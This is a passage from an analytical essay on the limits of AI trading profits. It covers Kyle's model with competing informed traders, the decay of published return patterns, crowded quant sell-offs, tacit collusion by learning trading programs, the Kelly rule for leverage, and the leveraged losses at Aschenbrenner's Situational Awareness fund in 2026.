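The table leaves out several large private trading firms and nearly all hedge funds. Hedge funds are harder to estimate because most of their return is not alpha. According to Fortune (2026), Millennium, which manages $83.5 billion, gained 10.5% in 2025, and Citadel's flagship fund gained 10.2%. Cash earned about 4% that year. The 100 largest hedge funds manage about $3.2 trillion, so each percentage point of alpha would add about $32 billion.

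These funds give some further evidence that size hurts returns most where trades are quick. Hedgeweek's *Largest hedge funds lag behind wider industry in H1 2026* reports that, among funds that exploit small price differences between related securities, the largest returned 2.9% in the first half of 2026, while the wider group returned 5.4%. Among funds that buy some shares and short others, the largest did slightly better than the rest.

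A fair guess is that machine-driven funds and trading firms together earn around $100 billion a year before staff and technology costs, though this could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Kadan and Manela's estimate of what informed traders take from uninformed ones came to about $61 billion when scaled up to the world's stock markets. Their estimate uses a completely different method and leaves out market makers' own earnings, so the closeness of the two figures is mildly reassuring.

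OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualised revenue at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, about half of what Jane Street made that year. AI companies' sales have been growing quickly, so trading may soon look smaller next to them. An AI company that captured a tenth of all trading profits would earn about $10 billion a year before costs, but it would have to set up a trading firm to do so, and it might earn as much by selling its model to existing firms.

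These figures make a return of 2% a day look even less plausible. An AI that started with $1 million and kept up that rate would have to make about $62 billion on the last day of its third year, as much as Jane Street, Hudson River Trading and Citadel Securities together made in all of 2025. The square-root law estimate of $21 billion a year, which assumed a very generous edge in every share, is much closer to what real firms earn. It falls between the 2025 revenues of Citadel Securities and Jane Street.

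### Why a better trader could take more

Past profits show how much existing traders could earn while competing with each other, but they are a poor guide to what an AI could earn from price changes that nobody has been able to predict. When a drug company's shares jump on trial results, most of the gain goes to whoever happened to own them, rather than to a trading firm that forecast the results. An AI that could predict the results would earn money that no trader systematically earns today.

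The total also changes from year to year. Citadel Securities earned three times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in the same quarter of 2025 because prices moved more, which made a given skill at predicting them worth more.

However, a better forecaster could not capture the existing $100 billion by forecasting alone. Much of that money pays market makers for standing ready to trade all day and holding shares that may fall. Better forecasts would help a market maker avoid trading with people who know more, but it would also need capital, connections to dozens of exchanges and customers who send it their orders.

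Other investors' tolerance for losses probably sets a looser limit. If shareholders paid the whole $100 billion, they would lose about 0.07% of their wealth a year, which hardly anyone would notice. A trader that took ten times as much would cost them about 0.66% a year, roughly what many active funds charge. Many people have already moved to index funds to avoid fees of that size, and many investors would probably trade less to avoid similar trading losses.

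## Whether an advantage lasts once others copy it

A record like Medallion's gives other traders a strong reason to copy it. The forum commenters disagreed about whether anyone could copy an AI. One thought that other traders would be largely unable to imitate its tactics, so its edge would last until they left the market. In a separate LessWrong discussion, another commenter pictured everyone using GPT-4 to make money. Each copy would use up the opportunities the others were looking for, until nobody had any alpha. The commenter thought even a superintelligent trader would fail, because "5000 other competing systems rob it of alpha".

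Both could be right, because they assume different things about what the rivals know. Kyle's model gives an idea of how much that matters.

### Kyle's model with several informed traders

In the basic model, one trader knows a share's true value, hides its order among those of noise traders, and earns *σ_v* *σ_u* / 2 on average. Now suppose that *n* traders know the value. If every other informed trader orders *x* shares, trader *i* expects a profit of

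(v − p₀ − λ(xᵢ + (n − 1)x)) × xᵢ

Each trader chooses the order that makes its own profit largest and ignores the fact that its buying raises the price for the others. When they all do this, each orders

x = (v − p₀) / ((n + 1)λ)

Together they move the expected price *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way to the true value, while a single trader would stop halfway. Working out *λ* as before gives

λ = √n × σ_v / ((n + 1) × σ_u)

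combined expected profit = σ_v × σ_u × √n / (n + 1)

In the earlier example of a drug company, the standard deviation was $5 for the share's value and 100,000 shares for the noise traders' orders:

| Traders who know the value | Combined average profit | Average profit for each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| 2 | $235,700 | $117,900 |
| 10 | $143,700 | $14,400 |
| 100 | $49,500 | $495 |
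| 5,001 | $7,070 | $1.41 |

Ten traders together earn about 58% of what one would earn alone, or about 6% each. With 5,000 competing systems, the AI would average $1.41, which would hardly cover the cost of running it. If the traders could trade several times before the news came out, each would hurry to buy before the others, and the profit would shrink further.

Profits fall because the traders all know the same thing. If each of ten traders instead knew a different, unrelated tenth of the information, no trader's orders would, on average, push the price against another's, and together the ten would earn the full $250,000.

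A far more capable AI would probably know what its rivals know and something else besides. To model this, split *v* − *p₀* into a part *c* that everyone knows and an unrelated part *s* that only the AI knows. With *m* informed traders, including the AI, its best order is

c / ((m + 1)λ) + s / 2λ

So it competes with its rivals on the shared part and trades as a monopolist on the rest. These are the average profits with ten rivals, measuring information as variance:

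| Share of the AI's information that the rivals have | AI's profit | Each rival's profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $250,000 | $0 |
| Half | $159,000 | $4,300 |
| Nine tenths | $51,000 | $10,200 |
| All | $12,600 | $12,600 |

An AI that stayed somewhat ahead would therefore keep a good part of its profit, even against ten competent rivals. It would lose most of that profit only if the rivals learned nearly all the information it had.

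### How fast published patterns fade

Alpha decay is the fall in a strategy's alpha over time, especially after others learn of it. Academic publication is a rough test of this, because it reveals a profitable pattern to everyone at once. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff followed 97 patterns from 80 studies. For each pattern, they measured the return from buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and shorting the fifth with the lowest. They compared this return during the period the original study covered, between the end of that period and publication (56 months on average), and after publication.

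The average pattern earned 58.2 basis points a month in the original data. It earned 26% less after those data ended and 58% less after publication. The difference between these two declines helps separate three possible causes of decay.

Some patterns were never real, or looked stronger than they were because researchers publish the signals that happened to do well. Returns to such a pattern should fall as soon as the original data end, before most traders have heard of it. The 26% drop is an upper limit on this effect because some traders read drafts and start copying before publication.

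Copying would explain the other 32 percentage points. After publication, investors traded the shares in these portfolios more, and short sellers increasingly targeted the ones the published strategies shorted. Returns also fell less when the shares were hard to trade or carried a lot of company-specific risk, since copiers would be most reluctant to trade those shares.

Market changes such as cheaper trading and faster computers could also have reduced the returns from every pattern at once, published or not. But the drop after publication remained when McLean and Pontiff allowed for a general trend over time and for conditions common to all patterns in the same month.

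The figures depend on the sample. An earlier draft of the paper (McLean and Pontiff, 2013) used 82 patterns and found declines of about 10% and 35%. Between versions, the estimated effect of luck more than doubled, while the estimated effect of publication rose only from 25 to 32 percentage points.

*Why and how systematic strategies decay*, a paper from the trading firm Capital Fund Management, gives more weight to luck. Patterns differed in how much of their Sharpe ratio they lost, and the year of publication explained 30% of that variation. Each year, newly published patterns lost five percentage points more than those published the year before. This could be because more money was invested in them, or because researchers were trying more patterns to find a new one. But the other important predictors, such as the number of operations needed to calculate the signal, pointed to overfitting,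 meaning that researchers had fitted their signals too closely to chance features of the data. An AI that searched through millions of complicated signals would run the same risk, and some of its apparent decay would not be caused by rivals.

The patterns still earned about 24.5 basis points a month after publication, or roughly 3% a year before trading costs. This contradicts the prediction that copying eliminates alpha, unless trading costs or compensation for risk explain the remaining return. However, the data end in 2013, when copying a strategy from a journal article still took a skilled programmer some time.

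### A news strategy that faded as language models spread

ChatGPT gave many traders the same new tool within a few months. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) tested a strategy that any of them could have copied. They asked GPT-4 whether headlines about 4,123 American companies were good or bad for the share price. The strategy was to buy shares with good news and short those with bad news. The headlines ran from October 2021 to May 2024, after the model's training data ended, so that data could not have included the price movements that followed.

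Trading on overnight headlines earned an average of 34 basis points a day before costs. Prices usually moved in the right direction at once, before anyone could trade on the headline, then drifted further that way for a day or two. The drift was strongest for small companies and bad news. Only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could have profited from it.

The strategy's annualised Sharpe ratio fell steadily:

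| Period | Sharpe ratio |
| --- | --- |
| October to December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January to May 2024 | 1.22 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang describe this decline as suggestive evidence that language models were making prices more efficient. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the Sharpe ratios come from short periods. A Sharpe ratio measured over *T* years has a standard error of about 1/√*T*, which is 2 for a single quarter and 1.5 for five months, so the fall from 6.54 to 1.22 is only about 2.1 standard errors. The timing doesn't fit very well either. The biggest drop came between 2021 and 2022, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-4 until March 2023, so only a small circle could have been copying this strategy by then. Traders with older language models may have been doing something similar, or the falling market of 2022 may have suited the strategy less. The decline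 after 2022 fits the timing better, but it is only about 1.3 standard errors.

Lopez-Lira thinks the basic ChatGPT strategy has probably stopped working, though it might do better in less efficient markets, according to i3 Invest's *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*. Wang's later test fits this view. GPT-5.6 Luna's headline scores still slightly predicted the next day's returns, but trading costs would have used up the profit.

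The same study partly supports the commenter who expected rivals to have trouble imitating a more capable AI. Over the whole period, trading on the next-day drift had a Sharpe ratio of 2.97 with GPT-4 and 1.66 with the weaker GPT-3.5. Most of the basic language models lost money. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 was especially large for news that takes some interpretation, such as company insiders' dealings in their own shares. A trader with a weaker model could not have copied GPT-4's trades just by putting in more effort. But no trader could keep this advantage for long, because OpenAI sold GPT-4 to anyone who wanted it.

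### When copiers sell at the same time

Copying can also make a strategy riskier while it still works, because it leads to crowding, in which many traders hold the same positions for the same reasons. A fund can estimate how far its own selling would move the price, but it usually doesn't know how many others would be selling too. Under the square-root law, ten equal funds that sell the same holdings at once move the price about 3.2 times (√10) as far as one fund would.

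In August 2007, many computer-driven funds discovered how many others were making similar trades. They held hundreds of shares and shorted hundreds of others, which was supposed to protect them from market swings. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, could not see the funds' positions, so they simulated a simple strategy that buys the previous day's losers and shorts its winners. That strategy also lost heavily during the week of 6 August.

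On Tuesday 7 and Wednesday 8 August, these funds took large losses although the overall market barely moved. Many cut their positions by selling shares they owned and buying back shares they had shorted. That pushed prices further against every fund with similar holdings, and the losses continued on Thursday. Much of the price movement reversed on Friday, but the funds that had cut their positions missed part of the rebound. Newspapers reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month at some of the most consistently profitable funds.

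Khandani and Lo suggest that the slide began when the owners of one or more large portfolios sold in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages and other credit. They call this hypothesis tentative. The rebound is good evidence for it, because prices would not have recovered within days if the funds' forecasts had stopped working. In a follow-up, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transactions data and placed the main sell-off slightly earlier, between the opening of trading and 1 p.m. on Monday 6 August. They also found signs that market makers temporarily withdrew money starting on 8 August, which would have left fewer traders to take the other side of the funds' trades.

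Years of competition had made the funds more fragile. As more money went into trading the same patterns, returns fell, and the funds borrowed more to keep their investors satisfied. Suppose a strategy earns 10% a year on its positions, and a fund holds $2 of positions for each dollar its investors put in. The fund makes 20% a year, ignoring interest. If competition cuts the strategy's return to 5%, the fund needs $4 of positions per dollar to make the same 20%. A 5% loss on those positions then costs investors 20% of their money instead of 10%.

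Something similar happened more slowly in the summer of 2025. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025’s Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that computer-driven stock funds lost 4.2% from the start of June to late July, while American shares rose by about 8%. Shares that many funds had shorted did well, and profitable companies and recent winners did badly. Returns within several of these groups of shares also became less correlated, which MSCI takes as a sign that funds were partly abandoning crowded positions. MSCI had no data on the funds' holdings, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

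Such episodes continued in 2026. Mackenzie and Cooper's *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* reports that these funds' average gain for the year fell from 14.4% on 22 June to 10.8% in early July, after crowded trades lost money. In October, an index of funds that try to avoid market exposure lost 2.48%, its worst October on record, according to Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October*. Computer-driven funds in China did worse that month, with losses that wiped out their gains for the year (Hedgeweek, *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout*, 2026).

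Most of these losses were small compared with what the same funds had earned in good months. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025) notes that Qube's flagship fund lost 4.5% in July 2025 but was still up more than 13% for the year. So crowding doesn't make an edge worthless, but it does make a Sharpe ratio measured in calm years a poor guide to the risk.

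### Whether AI traders crowd together

The returns of AI-driven funds have moved together very little, which suggests that the funds did not all find the same patterns. Chen, Sialm and Xu found an average correlation of 0.021 between AI-driven funds, compared with 0.124 between other funds. According to NBER, AI-driven funds moved together less than other funds even within the same category of strategy. In terms of Kyle's model, they resemble traders who each know a different part of the information. If so, copying should have reduced their profits less than their shared "AI-driven" label suggests, and their fading lead may have more to do with other funds catching up.

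However, a low average correlation is weak evidence against rare shared losses. Suppose the monthly returns of two funds are unrelated and have a volatility of 3%, except that once in ten years both funds lose an extra 5% in the same month. Their correlation is about 0.022, very close to the figure for the AI-driven funds. An investor who looked at average correlations before August 2007 could have missed the danger of shared losses for the same reason.

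The study also covers funds that mostly built their own models. Traders who rented the same language model and gave it the same news would probably behave much more alike. The commenter who imagined everyone using GPT-4 pointed out that someone could profit from them by publishing fake news that tricked every copy into making the same predictable trade. That would be illegal manipulation, but the risk gives an honest trader some reason to avoid using exactly the same model as everyone else.

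### Trading programs that learn to hold back

In Kyle's model with several traders, profits fall because each trader buys more than would maximize the group's total profit. If the traders agreed to split the order a single trader would have placed, they could keep the whole $250,000 as a group. Such an agreement would usually be illegal. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that simple trading programs can learn to limit their trading without any agreement or communication.

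Their simulated market has two programs that know what an asset is worth in each period. There are also noise traders, a market maker, and investors who pay no attention to news but buy more when the price is low. The programs use Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a score for every order size in every situation and updates it after trading:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + ρ × best score available next period)

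Here *α* is the weight on the latest result, not the excess return that investors call alpha. It is 0.01 in the main simulations. The other constant, *ρ*, is the weight the program gives to future profits, and is 0.95. At first the programs choose many orders at random, but they increasingly choose the order with the highest score.

Two competing traders would each order (*v* − *p₀*) / (3*λ*), while two partners splitting the best joint order would each order (*v* − *p₀*) / (4*λ*). If *λ* is the same in both cases, ordering less raises their profits by 12.5%. With little noise trading, the programs achieved about three quarters of the possible gain and earned about 10% more than they would have by competing.

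They did this with a price-trigger strategy. When there is little noise, the last price roughly indicates how much the other program traded. As long as the price has moved moderately in response to news, both programs place small orders. If it moves too far, both place large orders for about two periods, which lowers their profits, and then return to small ones. Each program has learned only which order size is most profitable after a moderate or large price move, and doesn't understand the large orders as a punishment.

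Dou and colleagues tested this by adding unexpected noise orders. Tiny orders produced no reaction on average, but larger ones made both programs trade aggressively in the next period. When the researchers stopped the programs from seeing the previous price, the extra profit disappeared.

With a lot of noise trading, neither program can tell from prices what the other did. Both still placed smaller orders, but because of a flaw in how they learn. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a large order is equally likely to gain $110 or lose $90, while a small order always gains $5. The large order earns more on average, but a program that loses $90 on its first one gives large orders a low score and may never try one again. If it gains $110 instead, it keeps placing large orders until a few losses correct the score. Because scores that are too low are less likely to be corrected than scores that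 are too high, the programs undervalue large orders. When both make this mistake, each benefits from the other's smaller orders.

The researchers call price triggers "artificial intelligence" and this learning flaw "artificial stupidity". In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to calling either one collusion, and asks how there can be secret agreements without agreements. The label matters to a regulator, but it does not change the programs' profit.

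The result supports the second commenter's qualification that the argument fails when there are only a few players, but it is harder to apply to thousands of copies. If *λ* did not change, ten traders who held back perfectly would earn about three times as much as ten who competed, so they would have more to gain from holding back than two traders would. But Dou and colleagues found that holding back worked less well as the number of informed traders rose. Their model also doesn't let new traders enter, and a newcomer could profit from the mispricing the others left.

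The programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle on stable strategies. At one trade a minute, 20 million periods would take about 200 years of stock-market trading. Firms do train trading programs in simulated markets, where that many trials are feasible, but a program would learn to hold back there only if the simulation included rivals that were also learning.

### Why learning traders can also hurt each other

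Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, found that learning traders interfere with each other and earn less than they could. The researchers simulated a market using data on ten American shares and real investors' demand for them. Each AI trader divided its money between one share and a riskless asset. Nobody told it which public signals predicted returns or how far its trades would move prices, so it had to learn both by experimenting.

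The traders learned the right general behaviour, buying more when the signals were good and reducing their positions as their accounts grew, since larger orders moved prices more. But every experimental trade moved the price for the others, so a trader that bought a share and saw it rise couldn't tell whether its signal had been right or another trader had placed a random order. With more AI traders in the market, what each one learned from its trades became less reliable, and the traders responded to competition by taking positions that were too large. Their profits fell further behind those of an ideal trader who already understood the market.

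The results differ from those of Dou and colleagues partly because Gufler and colleagues deliberately kept their traders from seeing anything that depended on past trades. No trader could react to another's aggressive order, as price-trigger strategies require. The traders also had more to learn, because Dou and colleagues' programs already knew what the asset was worth and only had to choose how much to trade. Noise from rivals therefore could not mislead those programs about the value.

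The learning method probably also matters. Simple Q-learning scores each order size separately, so one unlucky result can permanently rule out a size. Gufler and colleagues used neural networks, which apply what they learn from one trade to similar trades, so one loss is less likely to rule out a large order.

In both simulations, prices ended up further from the asset's value, or more predictable, than they would have been with fully rational competitors. That leaves room for a trader who reasons better than the learning programs to profit. An AI that understood how its rivals had learned might recognise their excessive caution or oversized positions, and trade against either. The prediction that copies of a model would leave no alpha assumes both that they share the same information and that they compete perfectly, and the programs in these simulations did not compete perfectly.

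### What protects an edge

Secrecy is the most obvious protection against copying, and McLean and Pontiff's work gives a rough idea of its value. They estimate that publication reduced a pattern's return by about a third of its original level, even though copiers still had to build the strategy themselves. Funds know secrecy is valuable. Those involved in the events of August 2007 would not disclose their strategies, so Khandani and Lo had to study the episode from the outside. But a trader can't keep its information entirely secret, because its orders move prices.

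Private data protect an advantage even after rivals know the method. A competitor may hear that a fund forecasts sales from card payments, but it can't copy the forecasts without similar data. Rivals with different data also do less harm, since traders who know different things mostly don't compete for the same profit.

Speed and low costs let a trader profit even from well-known patterns, when those patterns are too brief or too small for others to exploit. The price drift after headlines in Lopez-Lira and Tang's data was one such pattern. However, rivals with enough money can buy speed too, and then a faster computer only keeps a firm level with them.

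An AI could also look for profits where it has fewer rivals. In *AI Adoption, Mutual Fund Short-Termism, and Real Investment*, Huang and You studied American mutual funds that hired managers with AI expertise between 2010 and 2023. After the hires, the funds' trades became better at anticipating company earnings over the next year but worse at anticipating earnings more than two years ahead. The funds' annual turnover rose from about 60% of the portfolio to 81%. The prices of shares with more AI-driven owners were more informative about near-term earnings and less informative about distant ones. AI traders may therefore compete most in forecasting the next few quarters, leaving better opportunities for a trader who can forecast several years ahead. Those longer forecasts are harder to profit from, though, because much else can happen while the trader waits.

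All these protections only slow alpha decay, so a lasting business also needs new signals. Suppose a firm finds *k* signals a year, each of which earns *a* in its first year and loses a fraction *d* of its remaining profit every year after that. The firm's income settles at

annual income = k × a / d

If a firm finds five new signals a year, and each earns $10 million in its first year and 25% less each year after that, the firm's annual income levels off at $200 million. If rivals copy faster and the decay rises to 50%, income falls to $100 million, and the firm would need to find ten signals a year to stay at $200 million. A firm like Renaissance may owe its long record as much to a steady supply of discoveries as to any single secret.

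### An AI for sale and an AI kept in-house

Selling a trading AI to everyone would raise both *k* and *d*, because every customer could find signals faster but the others would find the same ones at about the same time. Profits would then depend mostly on what each customer added, such as its own data or cheaper trading. This fits Sheng and colleagues' finding that large hedge fund firms with AI specialists gained from generative AI while small firms had no measurable gain.

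The developer would also lose some of the total profit by selling the AI. In Kyle's model, if it sold the AI to ten firms and charged them everything they earned, it would collect only 58% of what it could have made by trading alone. With two customers, it would collect 94%. A developer might still prefer to sell because it may lack a trading firm's capital and market access, or because its customers have different data and so compete less directly. Selling to a few firms with different strengths could even earn more than trading alone. But a trading AI on general sale is probably no longer worth much to any one trader, unless the seller has another reason to sell it.

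An AI kept in-house would avoid this, at least until rivals built something similar. They could do so without learning its methods. A competitor that trained a comparable model on the same public data would reach many of the same conclusions, much as the AI analyst found profitable trades using information that fund managers already had. The AI's income would then depend on how much information it still had that its rivals lacked. In the example with ten rivals, if they caught up on nine tenths of the AI's information, it would still earn $51,000, five times as much as any of them. If they caught up on the last tenth as well, it would earn $12,600, the same as everyone else.

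## Whether a correct forecast can be financed until it pays

An AI that knows something its rivals don't may have to wait months for the price to reflect it, and the price can move the wrong way in the meantime. If the AI has borrowed money or sold short, it may have to close the position before the forecast comes true.

### How a correct trade can run out of money

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) describes a trade that looks riskless. Exchanges in London and Frankfurt offer the same contract for German government bonds, at 240,000 Deutschmarks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt, and deposits 6,500 marks with the exchanges as security. The two prices must meet by the delivery date, so the trader will make 5,000 marks by holding both contracts until then. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000 while the London price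 stays the same, the Frankfurt exchange immediately demands another 5,000 marks. A trader who can't pay has to close the position at a loss before the prices meet.

The problem is worse for traders who manage other people's money. In Shleifer and Vishny's numerical example, an asset is worth $1, and only a few specialist traders know it:

1. Pessimistic investors would price the asset at 70 cents. The specialists spend all they have, 20 cents for each unit of the asset, and this raises the price to 90 cents. They stand to gain 11%.
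2. The pessimism deepens and the price falls to 76 cents, so the specialists lose 15%.
3. Their clients see the loss but don't understand the trade. Some conclude that the specialists are less skilled than they had thought and withdraw money. The specialists now have 16.4 cents per unit, 18% less than before.
4. To pay these clients, the specialists sell some of the asset, which lowers the price further. Anyone who buys now will gain 31%, but the specialists own about 4% less of the asset than they did at 90 cents.

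If the clients had replaced the lost money, the price would have fallen only to 80 cents. Their withdrawals are still reasonable, because a client who sees only past returns can't tell a bad trader from a good one whose bet has become cheaper. Traders who expect such withdrawals keep some cash in reserve from the start. In the example, if the chance of a further fall is 50%, they invest about 17 of their 20 cents.

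Lenders can be quicker than clients. They usually demand repayment once the value of the collateral falls close to the size of the debt.

A fund can protect itself from withdrawals by locking up its clients' money for a year or more, but clients dislike being stuck with a manager who may turn out to be bad. *Hedge Funds Signaling and Optimal Lockup* estimates that the average manager who opens a new fund gives up 146 basis points of return a year to build a reputation, even when lockups are available. For funds that survive their first year, the estimate is 80 basis points.

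Shleifer and Vishny argue that in extreme cases other traders may not buy what the specialists have to sell, because most people who understand the asset have already invested in it and outsiders lack the experience to replace them. They give the example of funds that bought American bank shares as prices fell in 1990 and 1991. The shares kept falling, and many of the funds had to sell. Bank shares then did very well, but many of these funds did not last long enough to benefit.

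### The Kelly rule for one asset

A trader can reduce this danger by borrowing less. In 1956, John Kelly of Bell Labs worked out how much to bet for the fastest long-run growth. If a trader holds *f* dollars of an asset for each dollar of its own money, and the asset has volatility *σ* and an expected return of *μ* a year above cash, the trader's average return above cash is *fμ*.

Money grows more slowly than its average return suggests. A 20% gain followed by a 20% loss leaves 96% of the stake, although the average return is zero. In general,

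(1 + x)(1 − x) = 1 − x²

so swings of size *x* cost about *x*² over two periods, or *x*²/2 per period. The average squared swing is the variance, which for the trader's account is *f*²*σ*². Therefore

growth above cash = fμ − f²σ²/2

More leverage raises the first term in proportion to *f*, but the second in proportion to *f*². Growth is highest where its slope, *μ* − *fσ*², is zero:

best leverage = μ / σ²

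*Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning* (Brown, 2026) uses the example of a concentrated portfolio of AI shares with an edge of 40% a year over cash and a volatility of 50%. The best leverage is 0.4 / 0.25 = 1.6, which gives growth of 0.64 − 0.32 = 0.32 a year, or about 17% in half a year with compounding.

The risk of a large loss follows from a formula in Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*. If growth is positive, the chance that the account ever falls to a fraction *x* of its starting value is

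x^(2 × growth / variance)

For Brown's portfolio, the two formulas give:

| Leverage | Typical gain in half a year | Chance of ever falling to half the starting value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 13% | 13% |
| 1.0 | 15% | 22% |
| 1.6 | 17% | 50% |
| 2.4 | 13% | 79% |
| 3.2 | 0% | 100% |
| 4.0 | −18% | 100% |

An account grows fastest at the leverage set by the Kelly rule. At twice that leverage, growth is zero, and beyond that the account typically shrinks, even though each dollar invested has a positive expected return. Betting half the Kelly amount gives up only a quarter of the growth rate and makes a 50% loss much less likely. Thorp found that most cautious investors who used the rule preferred to bet less than the full amount.

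### Better forecasts and wrong estimates

A better forecaster can borrow more. If an AI had an edge of 80% in the same portfolio, its best leverage would double to 3.2 and its growth rate would quadruple, for a typical gain of about 90% in half a year. But it would still have a 50% chance of falling to half its starting money at some point, because at the best leverage the chance of ever falling to a fraction *x* of the starting money is *x*, however large the edge.

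These figures assume that the trader knows *μ* and *σ*. If the true edge in Brown's example is 20%, the best leverage is 0.8. A trader who believes the edge is 40% and borrows accordingly bets twice the Kelly amount, and its money doesn't grow. Underestimating volatility is just as costly, because if the edge is 40% but *σ* turns out to be 70%, the best leverage is again about 0.8.

Mistakes of this size are easy to make. After two years of returns with 50% volatility, the standard error of the measured edge is about 35 percentage points. A trader who picks the most promising of many opportunities will also tend to pick those whose edge it has overestimated. An AI could estimate its own errors better than people estimate theirs, but it would still have reason to bet less than the formula recommends.

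The rule also assumes that the trader can keep leverage constant by selling a little whenever prices fall. But prices can drop suddenly before the trader sells, and a fund with very large positions pushes prices down further when it sells.

### Situational Awareness in 2026

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, launched the hedge fund Situational Awareness in 2024 to bet on companies that would benefit from AI. Although people rather than an AI ran the fund, it tested whether foresight about AI could make money.

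In a letter of 24 July 2026, Aschenbrenner reported that his fund had returned 439% after fees in the first half of the year and suggested that clients add money. Six days later, Citadel bought a large part of the fund's shares in a rushed sale.

Richmond (2026), in *Situational Awareness' 13F Reveals an $11 Billion AI Bet*, reports that the fund held more than $11 billion of the memory-chip makers SanDisk and Micron on 30 June. Both shares fell throughout July, and by the 29th SanDisk was down 55% and Micron 36%, while the S&P 500 was down 2%. According to Faber (2026), in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*, the fund was also losing money on short positions in software companies such as Adobe, whose shares had risen sharply.

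The fund had made these bets with borrowed money, and its prime brokers, the banks that lend to hedge funds, wanted more collateral. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) cites reports of leverage of up to 400%. If that means $400 of shares for each $100 of the fund's own money, a 10% fall leaves $360 of shares, $300 of debt and $60 of its own money. The shares are then worth six times the fund's own money, up from four. To get back to four, the fund must sell $120 of shares, a third of what it has left. A 25% fall from the original price, with no sales along the way, would wipe out the fund's own money. The fund probably wasn't borrowing that much against its whole portfolio throughout July, or it would have lost everything.

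*His Wedding Guests Were Arriving* (Jin, Rudegeair and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aschenbrenner asked some of the largest hedge funds for cash. Citadel then bought the part of the stock portfolio that his fund had financed with loans, according to *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026). Son adds that Citadel paid less than the market price.

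Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, puts the July loss at 67% and says the fund has since stopped borrowing and suspended short selling. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports a 65% loss for the third quarter and an 88.5% gain for the year to September. These two figures are consistent with a 439% gain in the first half of the year, which would turn $100 into $539 before a 65% loss reduced it to about $189. Clients who joined at the end of June had only the loss and would need a 186% gain to recover it.

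### Luck, or a sound thesis badly financed

Brown thinks the 439% return should have worried investors. A fund with the 40% edge and the best leverage would have about a 0.35% chance of gaining that much in any half-year, or less than once in a century. With leverage of 4, the same fund's chance rises to about 9%. A fund with leverage of 4 and no edge would still have a chance of about 3%, roughly eight times that of the skilled fund at the best leverage. So the return is better evidence of heavy borrowing than of skill, unless the edge was far larger than 40%. For 439% to be a typical half-year return at the best leverage, the portfolio would have needed a Sharpe ratio of 2.6.

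The other reading is that Aschenbrenner was right about AI but financed the bet badly. In 2024 he predicted huge spending on AI infrastructure and trouble for software firms, and both have happened, according to a *New Yorker* article quoted in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026). The fund gained 67%, 33% and 56% in the last three quarters of 2025. SanDisk's data-centre business grew 437% in its 2026 financial year, yet its shares fell by more than half in July. The fund's holdings rose on the day news of the sale came out, as one would expect if forced selling had pushed their prices too low.

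However, knowing that a business will grow doesn't make its shares cheap if other investors expect the same growth. The July falls were also more than a brief mispricing that a better-financed fund could have waited out. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that the fund again held AI shares and options by the end of September, and that many of them then fell heavily. Shares in the computing companies Nebius and IREN fell 35% and 41% in October. The filing covers only the fund's holdings on 30 September, so the fund may have sold before these falls.

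On both readings, the borrowing was at fault, but they differ over whether the fund had an edge. A portfolio with the 40% edge that Brown supposes has a Sharpe ratio of 0.8, so distinguishing that edge from luck by the usual standard would take about six years of returns. The fund is only two years old, and nearly all its positions were versions of one bet. A trader can hold a defensible view of AI's future and still nearly lose everything on it, as this fund did.

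Brown points out that the fund kept its $5 billion stake in Anthropic, which was then a private company. Banks don't lend against shares that are hard to sell and have no daily price, so no lender had a claim on the stake. It still wasn't fully protected, because the fund was offering Anthropic shares for sale to raise cash, according to Faber.

### Which limits would bind an AI trader

An AI with an excellent forecast would face the same terms from lenders. A bank values collateral at what it would sell for today, and the AI couldn't easily persuade the bank that this price was wrong without revealing its forecast. Shleifer and Vishny make a similar point about human traders, who find it hard to reassure their backers because they keep their strategies secret to prevent copying.

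An AI that sold short would face demands for collateral even if it never borrowed cash, and a short position grows as it loses money. If an AI shorts $100 of shares and the price doubles, it has a $200 bet against the company and $100 less to support it. The fee for borrowing the shares is subtracted from the AI's edge, and the highest growth rate it can achieve is proportional to the square of that edge. If the edge is 20% a year, a 10% fee halves it and cuts the growth rate by three quarters.

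Some bets lose money every year until they pay off. Brown describes the investors who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash and paid for years to keep their positions open. A revolt among his clients nearly forced Michael Burry, one of the best known of these investors, out of the trade. An AI would also have to pay to keep its positions open, though it could avoid a client revolt by trading only its owner's money.

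An AI also wouldn't have to sell in a panic, and it could follow the Kelly rule exactly. But software doesn't do this automatically. The crypto agents that Barton and colleagues studied borrowed as much in volatile markets as in calm ones.

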